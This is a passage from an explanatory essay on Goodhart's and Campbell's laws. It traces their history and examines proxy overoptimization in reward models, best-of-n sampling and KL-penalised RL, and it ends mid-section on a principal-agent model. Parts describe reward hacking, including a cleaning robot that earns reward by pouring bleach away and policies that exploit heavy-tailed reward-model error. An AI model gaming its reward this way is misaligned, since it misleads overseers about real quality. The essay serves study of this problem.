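# Goodhart's and Campbell's laws as predictions of proxy overoptimization in machine learning

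## What Goodhart and Campbell said, and the machine-learning terms needed to test it

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, both from the mid-1970s, describe what happens to a measure once people use it to control or reward behaviour. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was thinking of the money supply. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who had moved into evaluating government programmes, was thinking of police statistics, school tests and casualty reports. Both noticed that an indicator can track something of interest quite well while nobody acts on it, but lose much of its usefulness soon after somebody does.

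The true objective is what a designer or institution wants, which is usually too costly or too vague to measure directly. The proxy is the measurable score that stands in for it. For example, a school board that wants educated children looks at test results, and a government that wants stable prices looks at the money supply.

Machine-learning engineers routinely work with proxies. They train a system by adjusting it in many small steps to earn a higher numerical score. For a task such as writing a helpful answer, that score can only approximate what they want. Unlike Goodhart and Campbell, they can also repeat the same exercise many times, vary how strongly they optimize the proxy, and record what happens to the objective. These experiments can test the two laws as predictions, provided one is clear about what the two men claimed.

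### British money, 1971 to 1975

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 on a two-year secondment and found that nobody else there was reasonably expert in recent monetary theory. The Bank soon asked him to study whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable, as he recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997). A demand-for-money function is an equation, fitted to past data, that relates the amount of money people and firms hold to their incomes and to interest rates. If the equation stays stable, a central bank can choose a growth rate for national income, calculate the quantity of money that goes with it, and move interest rates to the level at which the public will want to hold that quantity. Goodhart's study, published in 1970, found a fairly stable relation for both M1, a narrow definition of money, and M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing bank deposits.

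The Bank used this result as one argument for ending the direct controls on bank credit, which had been in force almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money responded reliably to interest rates, the authorities could do without the controls, and in September 1971 they dropped them under a scheme called Competition and Credit Control. In the two years to September 1973, M3 grew by about 26% a year, against about 10% for M1, according to the Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by its Governor, Gordon Richardson. Goodhart's equation for broad money had failed within a couple of years of being estimated. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) described the Bank's equations as "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

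The failure arose from a change in how banks competed for deposits. Under the old regime, the big clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed deposit rates, and caps on their lending gave them no reason to bid for deposits anyway. Once the caps and the cartel were gone, they competed hard for wholesale deposits, large sums that earned close to the market rate. Part of M3 now earned more whenever interest rates rose, so a general rise in rates no longer led the public to hold less of it. The gap between the rates banks paid on deposits and the rates they charged on loans now mattered more. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) points out that the cartel had kept such gaps fixed for decades, and nobody had any experience of what would happen when they moved. At times the gap was so small that a well-placed firm could borrow on its credit line, redeposit the money and arguably make a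 profit. This increased M3 without changing anything else in the economy.

Bank officials had partly foreseen this. In the autumn of 1969, three of them, including Goodhart, wrote internal notes with the common theme that if the Bank gave up both the ceilings and the cartel, it would need to keep some power to restrain banks from bidding for funds.

By 1975 similar equations had broken down in most developed countries. Goodhart was intrigued that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain the equation for M3 had failed, while the one for M1, which the Bank was not trying to steer, still held. He wrote *Problems of monetary management* (1975) for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. It contains the remark that made him famous, that a statistical regularity "will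 tend to collapse" when someone leans on it in order to control something. Most economists cite the reprint, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), where he opens by conceding that experience with the new British system had been "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart never claimed much for the sentence. In *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account that now circulates as a blog reprint, he called it "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "just some limited empirical observation". (The account reads like an earlier version of his 2025 entry of the same title in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*.) In his memoir he called it a "jocular footnote" and slightly misremembered the wording, writing that a regularity on which a government relies for control "will collapse" and omitting "tend to". He told an interviewer for Radix UK's *Big data* that he was better known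 for this one line than for perhaps hundreds of academic articles.

The joke did have some reasoning behind it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes a passage in which Goodhart explained that relationships estimated from the past depended on the policy in force at the time, with "no guarantee of their exact continuation" if the policy changed. The American economist Robert Lucas made much the same point more rigorously, in what economists call the Lucas critique. Goodhart's sentence gives forecasters no way around the problem, but Lucas, as Steele observed, gave them one, which is to model how people make decisions and work out how they would react to the new policy.

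The evidence covers only a few countries over three or four years, when the oil shock, the jump in inflation and a property boom and bust could have upset any monetary equation, as Goodhart acknowledged. The comparison between definitions of money is more persuasive, because the same shocks hit all of them. But central banks tended to pick the definition that had fitted best until then, and the best of several fits is usually partly due to luck. The chosen series would therefore have fitted somewhat worse afterward even if nobody had acted on it. However, Goodhart reported that the chosen series did worse than the others, which luck would not explain.

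Richardson used the idea as a forecast in his lecture. By 1978 M1 had kept a closer relation to incomes and interest rates than M3 had, so some economists wanted to emphasize M1. Richardson declined to do so because, he said, the relation had held over a fairly short period in which the authorities were not trying to control M1, and it might not survive the attempt. Monetary targets had meanwhile spread to all seven of the largest Western economies, as well as to Australia and Switzerland. Argy, Brennan and Stevens report in a paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia that most countries later changed the aggregate they targeted and two dropped targets altogether.

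### Campbell's pair of laws

Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, surveyed the difficulties of finding out whether a social programme has done any good. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, so the Sydney conference did not influence his thinking. The passage people now quote comes near the end, where Campbell put forward, "at least for the U.S. scene", two laws that he called pessimistic.

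Campbell made two predictions about using a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, one about the numbers and one about the work they measure. The more people use the indicator this way, the more it will face "corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes to damage the social processes that it was meant to monitor. Later writers usually combine the two as Campbell's law, but one can hold without the other. For example, a police station that leaves some complaints out of the register makes the statistic less accurate, but may be policing the district no worse than before.

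Campbell's fullest example came from police work. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Drawing on a 1966 study by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described how officers failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the case. This is hard to detect because no independent record of complaints exists. Plea-bargaining led to a more elaborate abuse. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries, since each confession raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The offender who confessed to the most crimes got the best bargain, and the police no longer sought whoever had actually committed the other burglaries. Campbell also cited reports that the main effect of President Nixon's well-publicised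 crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, as police under-recorded offences and downgraded them to less serious categories.

In the Texarkana case, contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons to teach children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that they had been teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Campbell's comment on the affair is close to Goodhart's remark about money. He thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence, but that once the scores became the aim, the tests stopped indicating much and the teaching suffered.

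Campbell took one example from the American literature on Soviet industry. The value, weight and number of goods a factory produced had each been useful measures of its productivity, but they stopped being useful when planners made them official targets. Managers with a value target made only one product to avoid losing time to retooling. A nail factory would make its largest nails to meet a weight target and its smallest to meet a number target. The country ended up with too many of some goods and too few of those it needed. Peter Blau had found a similar problem in an American employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and useless. When they rated staff by the number of people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on applicants who were easy to place.

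The "body count" in Vietnam began as an honest reform. Estimates of enemy casualties had been unverifiable and implausibly high, so the American military replaced them with a count of the dead the enemy had left on the battlefield. Commanders then started to judge battalions by this count. Having bodies to count became a military goal in itself, alongside or instead of controlling territory, in a guerrilla war where almost anyone might pass for a combatant. Campbell attributed Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre to this pressure, but he offered no separate evidence for that interpretation.

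Campbell warned that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", which is a fair description. He had gathered cases of indicators going wrong, and these cannot show how often heavily used indicators remain reliable. He also mentioned an exception, the cost-of-living index, which he thought was relatively immune to distortion even though it was already part of political decision-making.

Only the example from Chicago contains a real comparison. The city's elections had elaborate safeguards and its census had very few, yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and mostly trusted the census. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. For decades, officials had neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each census. The contrast fits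 the law well, but it is a contrast in reputation, and Campbell gave no figures for how accurate either count was. His suggested remedies, including outside evaluators and the use of several indicators at once, were equally tentative.

### How the popular wording arose

The sentence that most people now quote under Goodhart's name, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. It appeared in her 1997 article on audit in British universities, and she had examinations in mind. She drew on Keith Hoskin, a British scholar of accounting, who in 1996 had extended the law from monetary economics to any measure that becomes a target. Writing about the history of accountability, Hoskin argued that British educators began to mark written work around 1800, and that a mark both described what a pupil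 had done and set a standard for what the pupil should do next. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives Strathern's line as the standard formulation for examination performance.

Strathern's wording is easier to remember, but it makes a different claim. Goodhart was writing about a regularity, a relation between two quantities such as money and income. On his account, the Bank could have counted M3 correctly and still been wrong to infer other quantities from it. Strathern's sentence puts the fault in the measure and drops the hedge "tend to", so it has easy counterexamples. A thermostat, for instance, constantly acts on a temperature reading, and the reading stays accurate. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that much was lost when "statistical regularity" became "measure".

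Machine-learning researchers picked up the short form. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, listed Goodhart's law, in words close to Strathern's, among the reasons an artificial agent might earn its reward without doing its job. In an ordinary office, the amount of bleach a cleaner uses may be a decent guide to how much cleaning gets done, but in the paper's example, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on bleach use could pour the bleach down the drain. Scott Garrabrant then sorted such failures into four mechanisms in a post, "Goodhart Taxonomy", which the EA Forum's entry on the law dates to 30 December 2017. He and David Manheim described the four more formally in 2018. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, still starts from Strathern's sentence, and describes recent efforts to separate cases where optimizing a proxy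 helps the intended goal from cases where it does harm.

Goodhart has since worked on the problem himself. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) modelled a predictor that is trained on unmanipulated data and then applied to people who can alter their own recorded characteristics, at a known cost, to get a more favourable prediction. They showed that regressions with a penalty on large coefficients, a common family of methods, give biased predictions under those conditions.

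### What one could check

The weakest of these claims is that the proxy degrades, meaning that it becomes less informative about the true objective once someone acts on it. Goodhart and Strathern both assert only this.

Campbell went further in two respects. His phrase "the more ... the more" implies that heavier use should bring greater corruption. He also claimed that the process itself suffers, a stronger claim than degradation of the measure. Suppose a school starts drilling its pupils for a test, and scores rise by 20 points while real learning rises by 5. The scores now overstate the pupils' progress, but the pupils do know more than before. If the school then drills harder, scores might gain another 20 points while learning falls by 3. Only this second stage is overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving and begins to fall.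 The pupils have still gained 2 points of learning overall, so overoptimization need not leave anyone worse off than at the start.

Neither law provides a unit for measuring pressure. Campbell could compare a police force under scrutiny with one that nobody was watching, but he could not say how much more pressure the first was under, or at what pressure its figures would start to become unreliable. He could observe the true objective only through other indicators, which had their own faults.

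### Policies, reward models and the strength of optimization

In machine learning, a policy is a trained system viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Given a prompt, a language model's policy assigns a probability to every text that might follow, perhaps one in a thousand for one reply and one in a billion for another. Training the policy means shifting probability towards outputs that score well.

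Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good reply, so engineers build the score out of human judgments. They have the policy write two replies to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. Then they train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as the people who made the comparisons would. In the usual method the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer one reply to the other:

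P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give A and B the same chance of being chosen, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 88%. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. They can then train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, for as many rounds as they like, without needing a person for every judgment. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

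A reward model's score is a proxy for human comparisons, which are themselves a proxy for quality. The model predicts the comparisons imperfectly, especially for kinds of reply absent from its training data, and a person comparing replies in a hurry may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but without any further training. It draws n outputs from the policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this has no effect, and larger values of n optimize the proxy more strongly. The original policy doesn't change, but the selected outputs in effect come from a new policy that favours whatever the reward model scores highly.

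To express how far the new policy has moved from the old, researchers use the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π it is

KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), over outputs y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the new policy picks only from a set of outputs that the old one produced one time in 1,000, and keeps their relative frequencies, each of those outputs becomes 1,000 times as likely and the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

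For best-of-n the divergence depends on n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that a given output beats on proxy score. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of new probability to old. The average logarithm of this ratio is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under the new density, the average of log u is −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie; ties make the true figure smaller.

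With n = 4 the divergence is 0.64 nats, with n = 1,000 it is 5.9, and with n = 60,000 it is 10.0. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 takes sixty times as much computation but adds only about 4 nats. Researchers use n, the KL divergence or the number of training steps to measure optimization strength, meaning how hard they are trying to raise the proxy score. Campbell had no such measure. KL divergence is a crude one because it measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, so two policies that are both 10 nats from the same start may behave quite differently.

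Measuring the true objective by asking people to judge every output at every level of optimization pressure would cost too much, so some experimenters use a fixed reward model instead. They call it the gold reward model and treat its scores as the truth by definition. They then train a separate proxy on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimize against that proxy, and track the gold score. This makes the loss on the true objective cheap to measure, but it assumes that a model can stand in for what people want.

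### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant and Manheim's four variants differ in why the proxy and the objective part company.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the true objective plus error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. A manager who hires the candidate with the best interview out of fifty will probably get someone who is good and who also interviewed better than usual that day.

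In the extremal variant, optimization reaches cases unlike those where the proxy was found to track the objective. For example, among amateur runners who cover 20 to 60 kilometres a week, those who run more may well be fitter, but an amateur who goes up to 300 kilometres a week to get fitter is likely to be injured.

In the causal variant, the proxy correlates with the objective but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not raise the objective. Steele gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales rise before weddings, and births follow a year or so later, so ring sales predict births. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings and still have children.

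The adversarial variant requires an agent that has its own aims and exploits the proxy because someone uses it to judge or reward. For example, a restaurant owner might pay for five-star reviews.

Most of Campbell's cases belong to the adversarial variant. The contractors, police officers and factory managers all knew which number counted and had something to gain from it. The British case is nearer to the extremal variant. Banks and their customers wanted profit and had no particular interest in what the Bank of England inferred from M3, but their behaviour moved interest-rate gaps outside the range of the data from which Goodhart had estimated his equation.

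Best-of-n sampling involves no self-interested party. The policy stays the same from one sample to the next and gains nothing from a high score, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring output. Because the procedure chooses among outputs the policy has already produced, it also doesn't force the proxy up from outside, the way restricting ring sales forces a number down. If the proxy still degrades, Campbell's corruption pressures cannot be the cause. The remaining explanations are error in the score and the unusual outputs that turn up in a large enough search.

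## Selecting on a noisy measure

Error in the score is enough to make a selected output worse than it looks, and in a simple case we can calculate how much worse. Suppose each output has a true value X and a proxy score M = X + Z, where Z is the error. X and Z are normally distributed and independent, so a good output is no more likely than a bad one to have a large error. We want to find the expected value of X for an output that scores m.

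One can estimate X as a fraction k of the score, measuring both from their averages. The best k leaves X − kM uncorrelated with M, since any remaining correlation would mean that the score held more information about X. The covariance of X and M is Var(X), and the variance of M is Var(X) + Var(Z), so k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). For quantities that are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so X − kM has the same average at every score. The expected true value is therefore

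E[X | M = m] = E[X] + (m − E[M]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E stands for an average.

If true values and errors vary equally, an output that scores 4 points above average is typically only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points come from error. If the same outputs were scored again with fresh errors, the top ones would on average fall halfway back to the mean. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived this result for reward models and showed that it also holds approximately when the error is not normal, as long as the error stays within a narrow range.

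### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

Let both variances be 1 and both averages 0, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Multiplying these distances by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score, and half of that is its expected true value.

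| n | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

As n grows, the shortfall grows, but so does the true value. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 but has a true value of only 2.3, which is still twice that of the best of ten. If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 has a higher score, about 7.2, but a lower true value, about 1.4. With this noisier proxy, a larger n still increases the true value.

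The proxy does become less informative among the selected outputs. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all outputs but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, where the scores are close together and most of the remaining difference is error. Strathern's sentence is true here in that the measure has become poor at telling the selected outputs apart, but there is no overoptimization.

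Independent normal error therefore makes the true objective lower than the proxy predicts, but never makes it fall as the proxy rises. If it does fall, there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues found that their gold scores rose and then fell, and concluded that either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or another of Garrabrant and Manheim's variants was involved.

### The optimizer's curse

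Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same shortfall in decision analysis, where a firm might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A decision-maker who trusts the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

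The disappointment is smaller when the alternatives really differ, because the best one then tends to be chosen for its true value. However, Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction because an error in their simulation had led the original paper to understate how much disappointment remains. When the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, although the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time.

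Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, then choose the highest adjusted value. Suppose true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8, so the estimate of 3 is the better choice. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a new shrinkage method on real data at Meta and reported that it reduced bias more than existing methods did.

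Shrinkage is less useful for best-of-n. If every output's score has the same error variance, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the procedure still picks the same output. The engineer only gets a more accurate estimate of its quality.

### When very large errors are common

These reassuring results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare in the tails of the distributions. Under a normal distribution, they become rare extremely fast. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^−tx for every t > 0. Power laws, in which the chance shrinks like x^−2 or x^−3, are heavy-tailed.

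Suppose an output's score is the sum of its true value and an error, and it scores 10. If both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10, because two moderately extreme values are much more likely than one very extreme value. If the true value is still normal but the error's density falls like x^−4, a true value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error.

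El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how the true value changes as one selects a smaller and smaller top fraction by score, for several combinations of true-value and error distributions. In most of their theorems the error is independent of the true value. When both are normal, the true value rises steadily, as above.

They then took a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails. If the error averages 0.1, an output with a true value of 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to clear a threshold of 2 as an output with a true value of 0. The ratio is the same at a threshold of 20, because however large an exponential error already is, it has the same chance of being larger by a given amount. Raising the threshold past 1 therefore leaves the average true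 value of the outputs that clear it at about 0.90.

If the error follows a power law, the average true value of the selected outputs first rises and then falls as the threshold increases. For example, if the chance of an error above x shrinks like x^−2.5, a perfect output is 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one to clear a threshold of 2, but only 1.03 times as likely to clear a threshold of 100. Almost every output that clears 100 has an enormous error, so its true value hardly matters. The average falls back to 0.5, where it would have been without selection, which means independent noise alone can cause overoptimization.

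If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether its tail is heavier than the error's. If it is, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme quality, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. If the error has the heavier tail, selecting on the proxy eventually works against the objective, but this may require very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the reversal appears only after selecting about one output in four million.

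As a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest selecting no smaller a fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and objective. With a correlation of 0.99, one could select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Yet in the example with normal errors, a correlation of 0.71 was enough for stricter selection to keep improving the objective down to one in 60,000. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how strictly one can select on a proxy, unless one also knows something about the tails of the errors.

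### Grades of failure

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sorted such outcomes into four grades, according to what happens as the score threshold rises towards its maximum:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays positively correlated with the true value among the selected outputs, and the average true value approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but the average true value still approaches its maximum.
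- Weak: the average true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average true value approaches its minimum.

The 2024 paper had used "weak" and "strong" differently, so the same mathematical case can have two labels. In that paper, a weak effect meant that the correlation among the selected outputs went to zero, and a strong effect meant that it became negative.

| True value | Independent error | Average true value under ever stricter selection | 2024 label | 2025 grade |
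|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Rises without limit | None | None |

The 2025 grades are more useful for most purposes because they follow the objective itself, but they describe only where the objective ends up. A true value that levels off and one that rises and then loses all its gains both count as "weak", although only the second involves overoptimization.

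None of these cases is strong in the 2025 sense, and no case with independent errors could be. If the error has the same distribution for every output, a better output is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any threshold, so the selected outputs can't be worse on average than the unselected ones. Independent noise can eliminate the gains from selection, but however heavy its tail, it can't make the average true value lower than it was before selection.

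### Why a KL penalty may not help

When engineers train a policy by reinforcement learning, they usually maximize the average proxy score minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. This penalty is meant to keep the policy near the outputs for which the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail when the starting policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail and a finite average. For any target score, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence.

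Their construction makes extremely high-scoring outputs more likely, though still rare. Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and scaling down the other probabilities to match, increases the average score by more than 10. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by more than 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first change would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

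If the high scores come from error, the true value may be no better than at the start, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. It also fits language models well, since the policy is the only source of randomness in writing a text and the score depends only on the finished text. But it shows only that policies with this outcome exist, and training might never find one. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that both the score and the divergence would grow under an ordinary penalty.

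They also proved a more hopeful result: relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the proxy scores have a continuous distribution. They found the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error when they selected outputs above a score threshold, under slightly stricter conditions on the tails. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to its unselected level if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the average true value grows without limit.

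In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. They proved that this limits how far the average proxy score can rise for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores. They also trained a small language model against one reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. In this setting, the gold score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but followed the proxy score more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties.

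This manipulation leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-n would still choose the same outputs. But reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, so it is sensitive to how far apart the scores are.

### The tails of real reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how reward models behave. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a real policy would produce. The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to gauge how heavy a tail is.

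Pythia's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens included one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The sequences it found were too improbable, and scored too little above ordinary text, to be useful for exploiting the penalty. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

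The evidence thus favours light tails, but it comes from two fairly small models and a search of a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also concerns the tail of the score, which could be light even if the error were heavy-tailed, because heavy tails in the error and the true value could cancel out. Kwa and colleagues considered this unlikely. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, which is why they had to create heavy tails artificially.

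If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value should keep rising, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that a better search might reveal heavy tails, or that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao's team worked, might differ from the open ones. But they thought the most likely explanation was that error and true value are not independent.

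### When error depends on quality

Errors that depend on the true value can do far more damage than independent noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which worse outputs have thicker-tailed errors, although the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality. Checking the mean and variance at each level would therefore reveal no problem. Yet as selection gets stricter, it favours the worst outputs because their errors have the thickest tails, and the average true value of the selected outputs tends to minus infinity.

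Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues gave an example in which the true value is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so the true value stops improving. (They put its limit at 0. In fact it is 1, since an output at the top of the middle range needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score.)

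Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence more systematically. They first took a true value and an error that are jointly normal with covariance c. At a high threshold m, the average true value of the selected outputs is approximately

m × (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

which reduces to the earlier formula when c is zero. If the true value varies more than the error, the multiplier is always positive and the effect is benign. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the true value, the multiplier can be negative, but then the proxy was pointing the wrong way from the start. In either case the expected true value follows a straight line as the score changes, so jointly normal errors can't produce a rise followed by a fall.

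In their other case, lighter error tails make the Goodhart effect set in faster, the reverse of the usual pattern. The true value is exponential, with a minimum of 0, and the error follows a power law but tends to be largest when the true value is small. When the measure exceeds a threshold m, the average true value falls towards 0 roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter error tail. This is a strong Goodhart effect. At a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 when b is 3 and about 0.0001 when b is 5.

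But the reversal depends on comparing the two at the same score. The fraction of outputs that clear the threshold also shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1), so a lighter tail makes scores above 10 rarer. Selecting the top one in 1,000 outputs instead gives an average true value of about 0.001 for any b. At a given level of selectivity, the tail therefore has no effect on the damage, which comes entirely from the link between large errors and low quality.

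Several assumptions behind these theorems are doubtful for trained reward models. The results in which true value rises forever assume that it has no upper limit, but there is a limit to how good an answer to a factual question can be. A model that reads texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so the scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, though they may behave as if they were over the range that matters. The theorems also describe the limit of ever stronger selection, and selection in practice may be much weaker. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the results on tail weight hold only for particular families of distributions.

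Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its error on that text is fixed. Texts with large positive errors probably share features the model has learned to score too highly. If people dislike those features, selecting for error also selects for poor quality. Kwa and colleagues suspected this was happening in Gao's experiments, but they had no explanation for why texts with high error would be bad.

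## What the measure leaves out

Texts whose scores are far too high may be bad because the qualities of a text compete for space. A writer with 300 words who uses more of them on whatever raises the score has fewer left for everything else, so the score overstates quality most when the neglected parts are at their worst. Economists had already studied this problem in relation to wages.

### Paying for one task out of two

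*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its main examples was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill the basic skills on the test.

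In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and into higher-order thinking, t₂. The school gains a benefit B from the two efforts, and the teacher bears a cost C, which allows for some enjoyment of the work. The school sees only a test result, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α per point. The teacher chooses the efforts that suit her best under that bonus, and the school chooses α knowing how she will respond. The best bonus is

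α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and the subscripts denote derivatives. B₁ is the benefit of slightly more effort on basic skills, and C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The denominator reduces the bonus when the test is noisy, because the teacher's income then depends partly on luck.

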